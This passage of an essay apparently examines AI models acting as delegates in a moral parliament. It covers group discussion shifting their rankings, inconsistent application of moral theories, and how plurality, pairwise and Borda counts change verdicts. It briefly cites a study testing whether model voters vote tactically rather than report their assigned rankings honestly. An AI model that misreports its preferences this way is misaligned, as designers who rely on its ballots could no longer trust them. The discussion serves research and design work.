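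Groups of people show a similar shift, which one earlier study attributed to greater sensitivity to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues find no single explanation for the shift in models. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when doing so had the best consequences, while groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some actions with the worst consequences. The evidence about motives is also partly inconsistent, because Keshmirian and colleagues report that the groups became more impartial overall, but their figures for five of the six models show groups becoming less impartial.

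In a moral parliament, a shift like this would have the same effect on votes as a change in credence. If discussion persuaded 16 of Julia's 31 deontological delegates to adopt the utilitarian ranking, the retrial would lose under pairwise majority, even though Julia would be no more confident in utilitarianism than before.

It is unclear whether delegates with assigned theories would shift in this way. The groups in the experiment consisted of copies of the same model with no assigned position, so no member had a reason to resist. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest giving members different starting positions as a next step. Until someone tries this, a cautious designer could record each delegate's ranking before and after the discussion. A delegate that changes its ranking should give a reason that is valid under its own theory.

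### Whether a model can represent a theory

Even without discussion, a language model may not apply a theory the same way twice. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested three open models with deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. For each theory and scenario, they asked three questions about the same situation, each framed differently. They then translated the answers into formal logic, with help from another language model and human annotators, and checked each pair for contradictions.

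The rate of contradiction ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. The highest figure may rest on very few answers, since three questions produce only three pairs, and seven contradictory pairs out of nine would give 78%. The variations also introduced slightly different moral tensions, so some apparent contradictions may be reasonable responses to different questions. The models are small (7 to 20 billion parameters), so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems available now.

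The problem would still be serious if it were much rarer, because copying one wrong ranking to all 34 of Julia's common-sense delegates changed the verdict under every rule. The program could instead ask the model separately for each delegate, varying the wording. For example, 20 answers might then be correct and 14 might wrongly rank acquittal above a retrial.

| Rule | Conviction | Retrial | Acquittal | Winner |
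|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices) | 35 | 20 | 45 | Acquittal |
| Pairwise (votes against the retrial) | 35 | – | 45 | Retrial |
| Borda (points) | 70 | 120 | 110 | Retrial |

The retrial now survives under pairwise voting and the Borda rule, even though the model was wrong roughly 41% of the time. Asking repeatedly also shows that the model is unsure, which copying a single answer would hide, but it doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time.

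### The missing comparison

Though several studies come close, a search of recent preprints found none that gives language models different moral theories, collects a full ranking from each model, and counts the same ballots by plurality, a pairwise rule and the Borda rule.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) tests whether language models vote tactically under plurality, Borda and instant-runoff when they can see everyone else's ballot. In some prompts, the researchers tell the model that honest voting is important. In others, they ask for the ballot that will get it the best winner. The researchers assign each voter's true ranking, so the study addresses whether a designer can trust delegates to report their rankings, but not whether a model can work out the ranking that a theory implies.

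In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives write statements and rank them. The researchers apply both Schulze's method and a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a score for each statement from its pairwise wins, to the same rankings. This isolates the effect of the counting method, as a study of moral parliaments would need to do, but the agents represent people's opinions, not moral theories. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) has several personas of one model discuss a problem, then compares simple, ranked and approval voting among them. These personas don't represent moral theories either. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) concerns moral judgments, but it combines different models' ratings of how acceptable an act is, so there are no rankings to count.

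Zohny's system already saves every statement and vote, so a researcher could compare majority and ranked voting by asking each member for a complete ranking instead of a single choice. Running each panel many times would separate the effect of the voting rule from random variation in the model's answers. Collecting rankings before and after the debate would show whether discussion or the choice of rule changes more verdicts.
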